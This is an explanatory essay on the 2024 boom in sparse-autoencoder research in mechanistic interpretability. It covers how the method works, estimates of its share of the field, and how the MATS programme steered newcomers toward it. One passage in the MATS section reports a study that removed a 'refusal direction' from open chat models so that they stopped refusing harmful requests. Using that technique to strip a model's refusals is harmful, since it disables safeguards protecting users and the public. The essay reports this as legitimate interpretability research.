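# The concentration of mechanistic interpretability on sparse autoencoders in 2024

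## What are sparse autoencoders, and what was the field before them?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. One of its tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train to express the first network's internal numbers as a combination of a few components, in the hope that people can understand the components one at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2023) made the case for SAEs within weeks of each other. A large part of the field took up SAEs over the following year. By January 2025, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues,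 2025), the family of methods around SAEs was the most popular way of splitting a network into parts without human labels.

### Why single neurons were hard to read

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Pythia-70M, a small open model that Cunningham's team studied, the list is 512 numbers long. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that researchers can see every activation and every parameter (a number set by training) but do not know what they mean.

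A neuron is one position in the list of numbers at certain layers. In image models, researchers have found some neurons that stand for one thing, such as a curve. Neurons in language models usually respond to several unrelated things, so the simplest guess, that each neuron has one meaning, mostly fails there. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues describe one in a small language model that activates on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, are also hard to interpret individually for this reason.

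The leading explanation also came from Anthropic. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) start from the idea of a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. They treat each feature as a direction in activation space, a fixed pattern across all the numbers in the list. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their patterns, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. They consider three definitions of "feature" and admit that a satisfactory one is hard to find.

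A list of 512 numbers has room for exactly 512 directions at right angles to one another, but far more if the directions may overlap a little. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use this extra room. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, others with overlapping directions look slightly active too. If each feature is absent most of the time, this seldom matters and the network gains by storing more features. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When they were rare, it stored more of them at overlapping angles. The team considered it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

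If the hypothesis is right, researchers need to find more directions than there are dimensions, which standard tools such as principal component analysis cannot do. Anthropic spent a good deal of time on the idea of building models without superposition, but gave it up because training can favour polysemantic neurons even when nothing is in superposition. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron that can only be on or off. Suppose that four features are equally common and never occur together, and that each predicts a different next token. The average loss is ¾·ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for one feature, but only ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. The team turned instead to dictionary learning, an older family of methods that express data as sparse combinations of learned directions. Neuroscientists had used it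 to study the visual cortex in the 1990s.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a simple form of dictionary learning with two halves. Write x for an activation. The encoder turns x into another list, f, which is usually much longer and whose entries are the latents:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

W is a grid of learned weights with one row per latent, b holds a learned offset for each latent, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from whatever is left:

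x̂ = Σ f_i·d_i

Here f_i is the value of latent i, d_i is that latent's learned direction (its entry in the dictionary), and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions so as to make this loss small across millions of activations:

L = ||x − x̂||² + λ·Σ|f_i|

The term ||x − x̂||² adds up the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The term Σ|f_i| adds up the sizes of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers choose the number λ to set the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The training data are activations without labels, so nobody specifies what the latents should represent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, still gives reconstruction plus a sparsity penalty as a common objective, although later designs control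 sparsity in other ways.

A tiny case shows the trade. Let the activation be x = (3.1, 4.0), and let the dictionary hold three directions: d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0, 1) and d_3 = (0.6, 0.8). Use the same three directions as the rows of W, as Cunningham and colleagues do, and set the offsets to −4.5, −4.5 and −0.06. The encoder computes 3.1 − 4.5, 4.0 − 4.5 and 5.06 − 0.06. Two of these are negative and become zero, so f = (0, 0, 5), and the decoder returns 5·d_3 = (3, 4). With λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51. The latents (3.1, 4.0, 0) would have rebuilt x perfectly, but their loss is 0 + 0.71 = 0.71. A slightly wrong account with one ingredient beats an exact account with two. (There is a loophole: longer directions would allow smaller latents and so a smaller penalty. Cunningham's team closed it by fixing the length of every direction at one.)

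Each latent in a sparse autoencoder produces only a number, so researchers have to work out what it represents. To label a latent, they run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent is most active, and look for what the passages have in common. Cunningham and colleagues automated this with a method from OpenAI. They took 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text, found the twenty on which a latent was most active, and had GPT-4 write a label based on five of them. GPT-3.5 then used the label to predict the latent's activity on ten more fragments, five that strongly activated it and five chosen at random. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, the label for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored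 0.19, and a label about actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11, which means it had no predictive value.

A label is therefore a hypothesis, and Lamsiyah and colleagues want researchers to test it on unseen texts, including near misses. Many papers, including both from 2023, call the latents "features", which confuses an entry in a learned dictionary with a property that the model represents. An SAE can learn latents that match no feature and can also miss features that the model has.

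Two relatives of the SAE appeared in 2024. An SAE describes what is in an activation, not how the model computed it. One relative, the transcoder, takes the input of an MLP (the block of neurons within a layer) and learns to imitate the block's output, again through a few active latents. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use the same loss as for an SAE, except that the target is the MLP's output instead of the original input. This makes a computation easier to trace, because an earlier latent's contribution to a later one is the product of the earlier latent's activity, which varies with the text, and a fixed connection strength that researchers can calculate from the weights alone. In a blind check, the team could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents, so the transcoder's latents were no harder to interpret.

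*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note, introduced the other relative of the SAE, the crosscoder. A crosscoder reads from and writes to several layers at once, so one latent can follow a feature through the whole model. It can also share one dictionary between two models to compare them. Any count of "SAE work" depends on whether it includes these two relatives.

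### The two papers of 2023

Cunningham and colleagues worked at EleutherAI, an open research group, at Apollo Research and elsewhere, and one of the lead authors was in the MATS mentorship programme. They showed that SAE latents in two small Pythia models scored as more interpretable than neurons, random directions and the output of two standard statistical methods, though the gap shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last. On a simple sentence-completion task, they also needed to edit fewer latents than principal components to shift the model's answer.

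Bricken and colleagues split the 512-neuron layer of a one-layer model into 4,096 latents that were far easier to interpret than the neurons. On a scale where scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable, the median neuron scored 0 and the median sample of a latent's activity scored 12. The researchers also showed that some latents affect the model's output as their labels suggest. For example, a latent for Arabic script raises the probability of Arabic characters when it is active.

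One of the paper's authors gave those scores, but he did not know which items were neurons, and a separate test with Claude, Anthropic's language model, supported the same conclusion. The Arabic case is hard to dismiss because Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and no single neuron showed a similar pattern. Neither paper could show that the method would work on a large commercial model.

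Both teams acknowledge an earlier report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge that had tried SAEs on the superposition problem. Anthropic trained its SAEs on 8 billion activations, far more than the 5 to 50 million that Cunningham's team used. A training run for Cunningham's team took less than an hour on one graphics processor, which a student could afford.

### The field they entered

Mechanistic interpretability was a small field. In 2023, a researcher named Gavin compiled a list of active AI safety agendas for the Effective Altruism Forum. Gavin guessed that about 80 people at Anthropic, Apollo Research, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and various smaller organisations worked full time on the ambitious version, which aims to reconstruct a network's algorithms from the bottom up. EleutherAI had about 12 more people and some 50 part-time volunteers, and roughly 15 people worked on activation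 engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations. These figures are loose, since the list left out most academics, who seldom describe their work as AI safety, and Gavin expected it to contain more than ten errors.

The most ambitious of the existing methods was circuit analysis, the search for the small set of network components that produces one behaviour. In a much-studied case, researchers looked for the components that let a model complete "Alice and Bob went to the store, and Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob".

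Their main method was activation patching. Sharkey and colleagues explain it with two prompts, one asking for the capital of France and one for the capital of Italy. A researcher runs the model on both, copies a component's activation from the Italian run into the French one, and checks whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. If it does, that component carries information about which country the prompt asks about. The test cannot detect information that the two prompts share, such as that the answer is a city.

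Others built toy models, networks small enough to understand completely. Nanda trained one on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and found that it had unexpectedly learned to add using Fourier transforms. *Toy Models of Superposition* took the same approach.

Probing is older than mechanistic interpretability. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to detect a concept. For example, they collect activations from harmful and harmless requests, then fit weights w and an offset c so that w·x + c is positive when the activation x comes from a harmful request. The weights define a single direction, and the probe takes very little compute to run. But someone has to think of the concept first and find labelled examples of it, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

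Circuit analysis had good tools, such as patching, but a circuit made of polysemantic neurons explains little. Probes could isolate individual concepts, but only ones that someone had already thought of. Researchers hoped an SAE would find thousands of interpretable units at once, without labels, including some that nobody had thought to look for. Patching also worked as well on SAE latents as on neurons. Given the evidence in late 2023, it made sense for many people to try SAEs.

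Gavin had already written, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability "probably has its share of people by now", while granting that it was an excellent way into AI safety, with plenty of ready-made projects. The same doubt applies to individual methods within the field. Too many people are working on a method when the next person to join would learn more by working on something else, but joins anyway because so many others have. Popularity alone doesn't show that this has happened, since a field held up by one obstacle has good reason to gather around a tool that might remove it.

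## How much interpretability work in 2024 was about sparse autoencoders?

There appears to be no published figure for the share of interpretability research that went into SAEs in 2024. Partial counts, and others that can be made from public lists, range from 6% to about half. Most of that spread comes from differences in what people count and what total they divide it by.

### Five things to count

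Counting papers is the easiest way to measure this work, but it gives a student's side project the same weight as a year's work by a large team. It also misses a good deal of work in this field that never becomes a paper. LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* (2024), a page of forum posts on the subject, includes an interim research report from December 2022, well before the two papers that made SAEs popular.

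The share of researchers working on sparse autoencoders is hard to measure because researchers divide their time and estimates of the field's size are rough. In *Circuits Updates*, an informal newsletter from April 2024, Anthropic guessed that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, 17 of them on its own team. Gavin guessed about 80 for 2023. Since the field was growing, the lower figure for 2024 probably reflects a stricter definition, or just the imprecision of both guesses.

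Institutional support for sparse autoencoders is hard to measure by funding, because grants usually fund a person or a project that uses several methods, and companies rarely disclose what they spend on one technique.

SAEs' share of interpretability work would look largest if measured by computing power. According to Anthropic, the computation needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps. The small test runs in its newsletter had 131,072 latents and 200,000 steps of 4,096 activations each, or about 819 million activations for a single site in a toy-sized model. A linear probe needs very little computation by comparison. SAEs could therefore have used most of the field's computing power while accounting for a minority of its papers.

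When people say that everyone was working on SAEs, they usually mean that SAEs got a lot of attention in talks, prizes, calls for papers and online arguments. A topic's share of this attention can be much larger than its share of the research.

### What the papers show

Bibliographic databases miss too much interpretability work to show what share of it was about sparse autoencoders. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, reports that a database search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. But a single one-day workshop on the subject at ICML 2024, a machine learning conference, accepted 93 papers.

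The survey of SAEs by Lamsiyah and colleagues cites papers on more efficient training, benchmarks and uses such as document retrieval, which confirms that there was a lot of work on SAEs. But surveys of SAEs leave out other interpretability research, so we can't use them to calculate what share of the work was about SAEs.

That leaves lists that somebody compiled for another purpose and that include both SAE work and other work. Three are public and small enough to classify by hand:

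- Belinkov, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Proceedings of the 7th BlackboxNLP Workshop*, collected 35 papers from an academic workshop on interpreting language-processing networks, held in Miami in November 2024.
- Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome-Interpretability-in-Large-Language-Models* is a copy of a public reading list that puts "SAE, Dictionary Learning and Superposition" under a heading of its own.
- Alice Rigg, an interpretability researcher, skimmed about 4,000 titles submitted to the ICLR 2025 conference, whose deadline fell in autumn 2024, and put the interesting ones in a spreadsheet.

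| Sample | Items | On SAEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and colleagues, all papers | 35 | 2 | 6% |
| Belinkov and colleagues, papers that examine a model's internals | 19 | 2 | 11% |
| Ecosyste.ms, research entries from January to early July 2024 | 98 | 18 | 18% |
| Rigg, first 97 entries, less nine she marked "not interp" | 88 | 18 | 20% |
| Rigg, the entries among those 88 whose authors she recognised | 28 | 10 | 36% |

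Each of these samples is biased in some direction. The BlackboxNLP figure is low partly because the workshop accepts many papers unrelated to a network's internals, such as those on personality tests for chatbots and questions about charts. Excluding those papers roughly doubles the SAE share, though it takes some judgement about borderline abstracts. A count of papers is also a poor measure of effort, as the two SAE papers show. One describes a way to train an SAE with less compute by starting from the SAE of a neighbouring layer. The other is *Gemma Scope*, for which Google DeepMind trained SAEs on every layer and sub-layer of two language models and on some layers of a third.

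The figure of 18 is the number of entries under the reading list's SAE heading. A couple of those are about superposition and don't involve SAEs, but at least two entries under the general heading belong with SAEs, one on transcoders and one on circuits built from SAE latents, so the errors roughly cancel.

Rigg's list needs more caution because her search words included "sparse" and "sae", which pulls in SAE papers that a neutral search might have missed. She also picked papers that interested her and remarked that roughly the first 120 rows were better than the rest, so the first 97 reflect her taste. On the other hand, classifying by title misses papers that rely on SAEs without naming them in the title. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits* and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* both work with SAE latents, as does *Mechanistic Permutability*, which matches features across layers.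 A paper on bilinear layers is presented as a way to read a model's weights directly, but the result Rigg picks out is a logic gate operating on SAE features. Counting these four raises the share from 20% to 25%.

The last row of the table covers the 28 papers that Rigg ticked because she knew who had written them, even though reviewing at ICLR is anonymous. The ticks are a crude marker of a community whose work one well-connected researcher could recognise. Of these papers, 10 have SAEs or dictionary learning in the title, and three of the four disguised cases bring the total to 13, or 46%. Among the other 60 papers, the share by title is 13%. The numbers are small (one paper more or less among the 28 moves the share by almost four points), and Rigg may simply have known more SAE researchers than other people did. Still, the gap is wide, and it suggests that SAEs accounted for a far larger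 share of the work in a close-knit circle than in interpretability at large.

*Mechanistic?*, a paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe in the volume edited by Belinkov and colleagues, distinguishes four uses of the word "mechanistic". The narrow technical sense requires a claim about causes, while the broad technical sense covers any look inside a model. The narrow cultural sense refers to a particular movement, which developed alongside the older community that studied language-processing networks, and the broad cultural sense covers all of interpretability. The BlackboxNLP papers come mostly from the older community, and Rigg's ticks are probably closest to the movement. So someone who says that "mechanistic interpretability" was full of SAEs and someone who finds them in one paper out of seventeen may both be right.

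About half of the 18 SAE papers in Rigg's list are about SAEs themselves, covering larger SAEs, more efficient ones and ways to evaluate them. The rest use SAEs to study something else, including X-ray reports, an image generator and a model's knowledge of topics that it ought to forget. A count of SAE papers also includes work on the shortcomings of SAEs, so it doesn't measure confidence in the method. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* studies the part of an activation that SAEs fail to explain, and *A is for Absorption* studies a way in which their latents go wrong.

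There is no published breakdown by method of the 93 papers at the mid-year ICML workshop, but the organisers' choices give some idea of the interest in SAEs. Their call for papers listed six topics and mentioned SAEs under one, "decoding superposition". They also wrote that they were "particularly excited" about work building on dictionary learning. Of the five prize-winning papers, one was about dictionary learning, and it received an honourable mention. The top three prizes went to work on the geometry of concepts, on reading information out of activations, and on testing claims about circuits. One in five is close to the shares in the two larger lists, but five papers are far too few to confirm them.

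### Dividing by the right number

The best-known figures on concentration come from MATS, a mentorship programme for new AI safety researchers. Its winter 2023–24 cohort of 63 scholars finished in March 2024 with two days of ten-minute talks, and interpretability filled the whole first day. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports that 52% of the talks featured interpretability and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability. In a later comment, MATS said that 44% of scholars were working on interpretability. MATS did not publish a separate figure for SAEs.

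The figures do set a limit. If MATS classed SAE talks as mechanistic interpretability, which is the natural place for them, then at most 37% of the talks were about SAEs, and only if every mechanistic talk was. Let s be the fraction of mechanistic talks that concerned SAEs. Then the SAE share comes out three ways:

- among mechanistic interpretability talks, s
- among all interpretability talks, 0.37s / 0.52, or about 0.71s
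- among all talks at MATS, 0.37s

If half of the mechanistic interpretability talks were about SAEs, those talks would make up 36% of all interpretability work and 19% of the cohort's work. A reader who sees one of these percentages without its denominator could easily mistake it for another. Quoting the 52% figure for all interpretability as evidence about SAEs would be a worse mistake, because 15 points of it are work that MATS did not class as mechanistic.

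The 37% limit may be too low, because some SAE talks may have gone under "concept-based interpretability", which MATS also listed among its research agendas. In that case the limit would be higher, but no more than 52%. The cohort also presented in March, before much of the year's SAE work had come out, so its talks are weak evidence about the autumn.

Anthropic's 17-person team made up 34% of the field, by the company's own estimate of 50 positions. Not all of them worked on SAEs, since the team's main groups were dictionary learning, attention and circuits. The groups' work overlapped, however, because the company was also using SAE latents to find circuits. Excluding a digest of other groups' research, the team wrote eight items for its April newsletter, and four were about dictionary learning: how its results improve with more computation, how to train SAEs, how strongly their latents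 affect a model, and a proposed new training objective. One month of one team's informal notes is a small sample, but this was the largest team in the field.

The number of people working on interpretability depends heavily on whether trainees are counted. If 44% of the 63 scholars in a single MATS cohort worked on interpretability, that is about 28 people, more than half the number of full-time mechanistic interpretability positions that Anthropic estimated worldwide. Counting only permanent jobs would leave out a large part of the workforce, which is also the part that could most easily change topic.

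SAE work made up a much smaller share of AI safety as a whole. Rocket and colleagues estimate that the field has about 500 technical researchers. If as many as half of the 50 full-time positions had gone to SAEs, that would be 25 people, or around 5% of those researchers.

### What people said at the time

Researchers described a share larger than a fifth. Nanda (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders*, an invited talk at a NeurIPS workshop, called SAEs "a big focus of recent mechanistic interpretability work". He led a team that worked on them, so he was well placed to know, but "a big focus" could mean any share from perhaps 20% upwards. CCN's *Keynote & Tutorial* (2024), from a computational neuroscience conference, lists a session on recent advances in interpretability that was to cover the field's important findings with a focus on SAEs. Neuroscientists who attended might well have concluded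 that SAEs were most of the field.

The word "bubble" in the title of agarriga's essay *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* describes enthusiasm and doesn't indicate how many people were involved.

The only figure in circulation is 50%. It comes from a self-described outsider who, in an online discussion in early 2025, asked how seriously to take some new criticisms of SAEs and mentioned in passing that half of mechanistic interpretability was SAEs. The commenter gave no source or definition, so the figure is best read as an impression of the field. It is not absurd, since SAEs account for 46% of the papers that Rigg recognised, on a generous count, and half of Anthropic's newsletter. In the wider samples, though, 50% is at least double the SAE share.

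One reason for the difference may be that people who estimate the share from memory tend to count the work they heard discussed. Researchers can spend weeks discussing a talk, a demonstration or a set of free SAEs from a big laboratory, while many papers on attention heads and model editing get little comment.

### Did the work stop after 2024?

Papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were still appearing in late 2026. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues came out in October, as did *ClasSAE* (2026), which introduces a variant that aligns latents with labelled classes, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which proposes sparse coding as a more consistent way to discover concepts. Sparse coding is itself a form of dictionary learning, so whether *Beyond SAEs* counts as a departure depends on how broadly the category is defined. Two more papers followed in November. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs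 Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) combines publicly released SAEs with eight new training runs of about 200 million activations each, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses SAEs to study what happens inside models trained on generated data.

Five works in two months show that researchers were still producing SAE papers. Without a matching count for 2024 or 2025, they don't show whether output rose or fell, and they don't measure the SAE share of the field. The field had also grown. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a third workshop for 2026 and noted that the second, at NeurIPS in 2025, had drawn more than 600 people. To use invented numbers, if a field grew from 100 papers a year to 400 while its SAE papers grew from 20 to 40, SAE output would double but the SAE share would halve. Something similar could have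 happened here, so a steady supply of new SAE papers doesn't show whether the field has largely moved on from SAEs.

There is weak evidence of a change in emphasis. The 2024 workshop's call for papers mentioned SAEs. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno built their programme around a debate between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches" and did not mention SAEs in their abstract. But that abstract is only a few lines long, and a proper answer would need the same list, compiled in the same way, for each year.

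### The range for 2024

SAEs were probably the largest single topic in the mechanistic interpretability movement in 2024, though no count found a share above half. Their share was probably between a fifth and a little under a half, and the top of that range is based on 28 papers and one researcher's acquaintances. Across interpretability research more broadly, SAEs accounted for between 6% and 25% of papers, depending on the list. They may well have taken a larger share of computing power and discussion, but nobody has measured either.

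## How did training programmes direct newcomers to sparse autoencoders?

Many of the people who wrote SAE papers in 2024 were new to AI safety research, and a good number came through MATS. What a newcomer studied there depended heavily on their mentor, though in principle it could be almost anything in the field. Several of the interpretability mentors were working on SAEs.

### A newcomer's route through MATS

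Applicants who wanted to work on interpretability in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort had to meet requirements set by individual mentors, whom MATS had already chosen. Rocket and colleagues say MATS chose mentors first because they are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects, and because the money available for participants depended partly on how much funders liked the mentors. MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants, and the acceptance rate ranged from 2.6% to 33% depending on the mentor.

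An applicant to Neel Nanda's stream (the group of scholars under one mentor) had to spend about ten hours, and at most sixteen, trying to make progress on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. The problem did not have to involve SAEs, but the task selected people willing to do this kind of research before anyone had taught them how. In *AI Interpretability*, an undated MATS page where mentors describe their streams, Nanda tells applicants they need no background in the subject. He also admits that he looks for "shared research taste", meaning excitement about the questions that excite him, though he advises against tailoring an application to it.

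Nanda accepted 30 people into an online training phase that ran from 20 November to 22 December 2023. He did live research for them and lectured on the field's core techniques and on SAEs. Reading groups covered four papers. Two of them, on the mathematics of transformers and on the Alice-and-Bob circuit, belonged to the older circuits tradition. The other two were *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*, which was less than two months old when the course began. The trainees also debated whether mechanistic interpretability was useful at all. Another 14 people audited the course with no chance of a place, so the material reached more than four times as many people as the stream finally admitted.

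In the last two weeks the trainees worked in pairs on a research sprint, and Nanda picked ten of the 30 mainly on the results. The successful pairs then continued their sprint projects in the ten-week research phase in Berkeley. A newcomer who chose a topic in a hurry, just after the lectures on SAEs, could therefore be working on it until March, or until July if they got a place in the four-month extension. Two weeks was enough to get a result that somebody could build on. In one sprint, a trainee fitted SAEs to the attention heads of two small models and found that between 20% and nearly all of the active latents were interpretable, depending on the training settings.

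That speed probably mattered, because when the programme ended, over 60% of the cohort still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety. Many in the extension phase planned their work around conference deadlines, including the one for the ICML workshop that had encouraged work on dictionary learning. SAEs suited people who had to produce a paper in a few months, because they took little compute to train on small models and many questions about them were still open.

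### How a few mentors can multiply a topic

Nanda was one of 23 mentors MATS named for the winter (4%), but he had ten of the 63 scholars (16%). MATS was short of money that winter and allotted places by the value it expected from each mentor's next scholar, so an experienced mentor might get four places before a less experienced one got any.

If a share s of a field's N researchers work on a topic, and a training programme adds n people, of whom a share c take up that topic, the topic grows by cn/(sN) and the field by n/N. The topic therefore grows c/s times as fast as the field. As an illustration, suppose, as before, that 25 of the 500 or so technical AI safety researchers (5%) worked on SAEs. If 12 people in a cohort of 60 (20%) also worked on them, the number of people on SAEs would rise by 48% and the field by 12%. Some participants leave the field afterwards, which lowers both growth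 rates, but the ratio would remain four to one if the same share left from every topic.

MATS knew about this risk. Rocket and colleagues warn that having too many mentors with one style of research might unintentionally steer the field's composition. MATS wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets" and counted an agenda's exploratory value in its favour. But it also considered what trusted experts thought of each mentor's agenda, and experts are more likely to approve of a line of work that is already popular.

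Mentors most often shaped a project that the scholar had helped choose, though some assigned topics or offered a list. Lee Sharkey, then at Apollo Research, asked applicants for a proposal and published nine example ideas, seven of which involve dictionary learning. These include applying it to audio models, completing the analysis of a well-known vision network, and testing whether a model really uses the features that an SAE recovers. He was open to proposals on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn, but warned that he was slightly less likely to accept them because he had no expertise in it. Mentors can only supervise work they understand, and a growing number of them understood SAEs.

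The other interpretability mentors on the same page varied more in their emphasis on SAEs. Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind wrote that he worked with SAEs a lot but did not require his scholars to. Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR AI mainly wanted to know how networks plan, and listed better tests of SAE latents as one possible project. Nina Panickssery of Anthropic and Hidenori Tanaka of Harvard and NTT Research did not mention SAEs, and Nanda did not mention them in his own description.

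The number of people MATS diverted from other work is harder to estimate. When it asked the winter scholars what they would otherwise have been doing, 37% said independent alignment research, with or without a mentor, 21% said working at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% said taking classes. An SAE project by someone in the last two groups probably added to the field without taking a researcher away from another method.

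### What the scholars produced

MATS was involved with SAEs before the 2023 boom. Sharkey says the paper by Cunningham and colleagues came out of an earlier round of the programme, when his stream teamed up with outside researchers through EleutherAI's interpretability channel. MATS therefore helped produce one of the two papers that made SAEs popular, and then trained people to follow up on both.

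MATS lists 19 papers from the winter 2023–24 cohort, three of which are about SAEs or transcoders. It lists 35 papers from the summer 2024 cohort, which had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors. Eleven of those 35 are about SAEs or rely on them.

| Cohort | MATS scholars | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | Jordan Taylor | SAEs trained to preserve a model's output |
| Winter 2023–24 | Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski | Transcoders |
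| Winter 2023–24 | Connor Kissane, Joseph Bloom, Robert Krzyzanowski | SAEs on the output of attention layers |
| Summer 2024 | Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann | BatchTopK, a more flexible limit on active latents |
| Summer 2024 | Anish Mudide | Switch SAEs, which are cheaper to train |
| Summer 2024 | Kola Ayonrinde | Sharing out active latents between tokens |
| Summer 2024 | Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce | SAEs as a form of data compression |
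| Summer 2024 | Adam Karvonen, Can Rager, Benjamin Wright | Testing SAEs on models of chess and Othello |
| Summer 2024 | Adam Karvonen, Can Rager | Testing SAEs by erasing concepts |
| Summer 2024 | Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann, Michael Pearce | Whether latents are basic units |
| Summer 2024 | Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau | Removing dangerous knowledge |
| Summer 2024 | Javier Ferrando, Oscar Balcells Obeso | How a model recognises names it knows |
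| Summer 2024 | Dmitrii Kharlapenko, Stepan Shabalin | How a model learns a task from its prompt |
| Summer 2024 | Matthew Siu, Sviatoslav Chalnev | Steering a model with fewer side effects |

The table lists six different scholars from the winter and sixteen from the summer, or about 10% and 18% of their cohorts. These are minimum figures because MATS does not list everything its scholars did. Nanda, Conmy or Sharkey co-authored eleven of the fourteen papers, which shows the influence of a few mentors.

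Scholars working with these mentors did not always work on SAEs. The most-cited paper on the summer list, by a wide margin, came from two scholars and a team that included Nanda, and it did not need an SAE. In each of 13 open chat models, Andy Arditi, Aaquib Syed and their co-authors found a single direction in activation space that controls whether the model refuses a request. Erasing the direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

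Four of the summer projects tried to build better SAEs. BatchTopK shows how narrow such a project could be. An earlier design, the TopK SAE, keeps a fixed number k of latents active for every token and sets the rest to zero. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda applied the limit to a whole batch instead. With four tokens and k = 2, their method keeps the eight largest values across all four, so two easy tokens might use one latent each, a third might use two, and a hard one might use four. The average stays at two, and the reconstruction improves. This was useful engineering, but only for people who had already decided to use SAEs.

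The other projects produced more evidence on whether SAEs worked. In the winter, Taylor and his co-authors worried that an SAE might learn the structure of its training data rather than the computation inside the model. They trained SAEs to preserve the model's output when the reconstruction replaced the original activation, and these SAEs explained more of the model's performance with fewer latents. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary of a first and found that single latents often split further, as when a latent for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that SAEs do not find a unique and complete set of basic units, though SAEs may still be useful. Farrell, Lau and Conmy used SAE latents to make a model forget some biology relevant to weapons. When they tried to remove several topics at once, the side effects were at least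 as large as those of an existing method.

Some results were more encouraging. Ferrando and Obeso's team used SAEs to find directions that track whether a model recognises the athlete or film in a question. By changing these directions, they could make the model refuse questions about famous people or invent facts about people who did not exist. The programme led newcomers to study SAEs, but it did not lead all of them to endorse the method. At the end of 2024, Nanda used his NeurIPS talk to assess how well SAEs had worked that year and what their biggest problems were.

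### The origin of SAEBench

SAEBench, the best-known evaluation suite for SAEs, also started at MATS. Researchers had been judging SAEs mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations and how few latents they used. Neither metric measures whether the latents mean anything, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare them with.

Karvonen and Rager worked on this problem in two projects. In the first, with Wright and others, they studied small models trained on records of chess and Othello games. A board position provides a natural list of properties that a good SAE should recover, such as "there is a knight on F3". In the second, they adapted a procedure called SHIFT to test SAEs on ordinary language models. SHIFT starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on a misleading cue, such as a person's gender when the task is to identify a profession. A human annotator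 picks out the SAE latents that seem irrelevant to the task, and the researcher switches them off. If the SAE has separated the two concepts well, the classifier stops using the misleading cue but keeps the useful information.

Karvonen and Rager automated the test by replacing the annotator with a language model. MATS also describes their second measure, Targeted Probe Perturbation, which scores how well an SAE separates similar concepts. Both measures could distinguish between SAEs with different designs and training settings.

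According to MATS's profile *Adam Karvonen*, Karvonen and Rager were both in Nanda's stream in summer 2024 and planned to release SAEBench during the extension that followed. MATS's *Can Rager* lists Nanda and Decode Research, a new organisation that builds interpretability tools, as their collaborators. Rager had a degree in physics and had moved into interpretability through two other training programmes, ARENA and AI Safety Camp. Before MATS, he had worked on finding circuits, including circuits made of SAE latents.

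### Exercises and projects elsewhere

ARENA is a course that teaches the programming skills for AI safety research. Callum McDougall wrote a set of exercises on SAEs for its third round, in early 2024, and published them separately as *sae-exercises-mats* after talking to Nanda and others in the MATS interpretability streams. Four of the six exercises are about superposition, and the other two are about SAEs.

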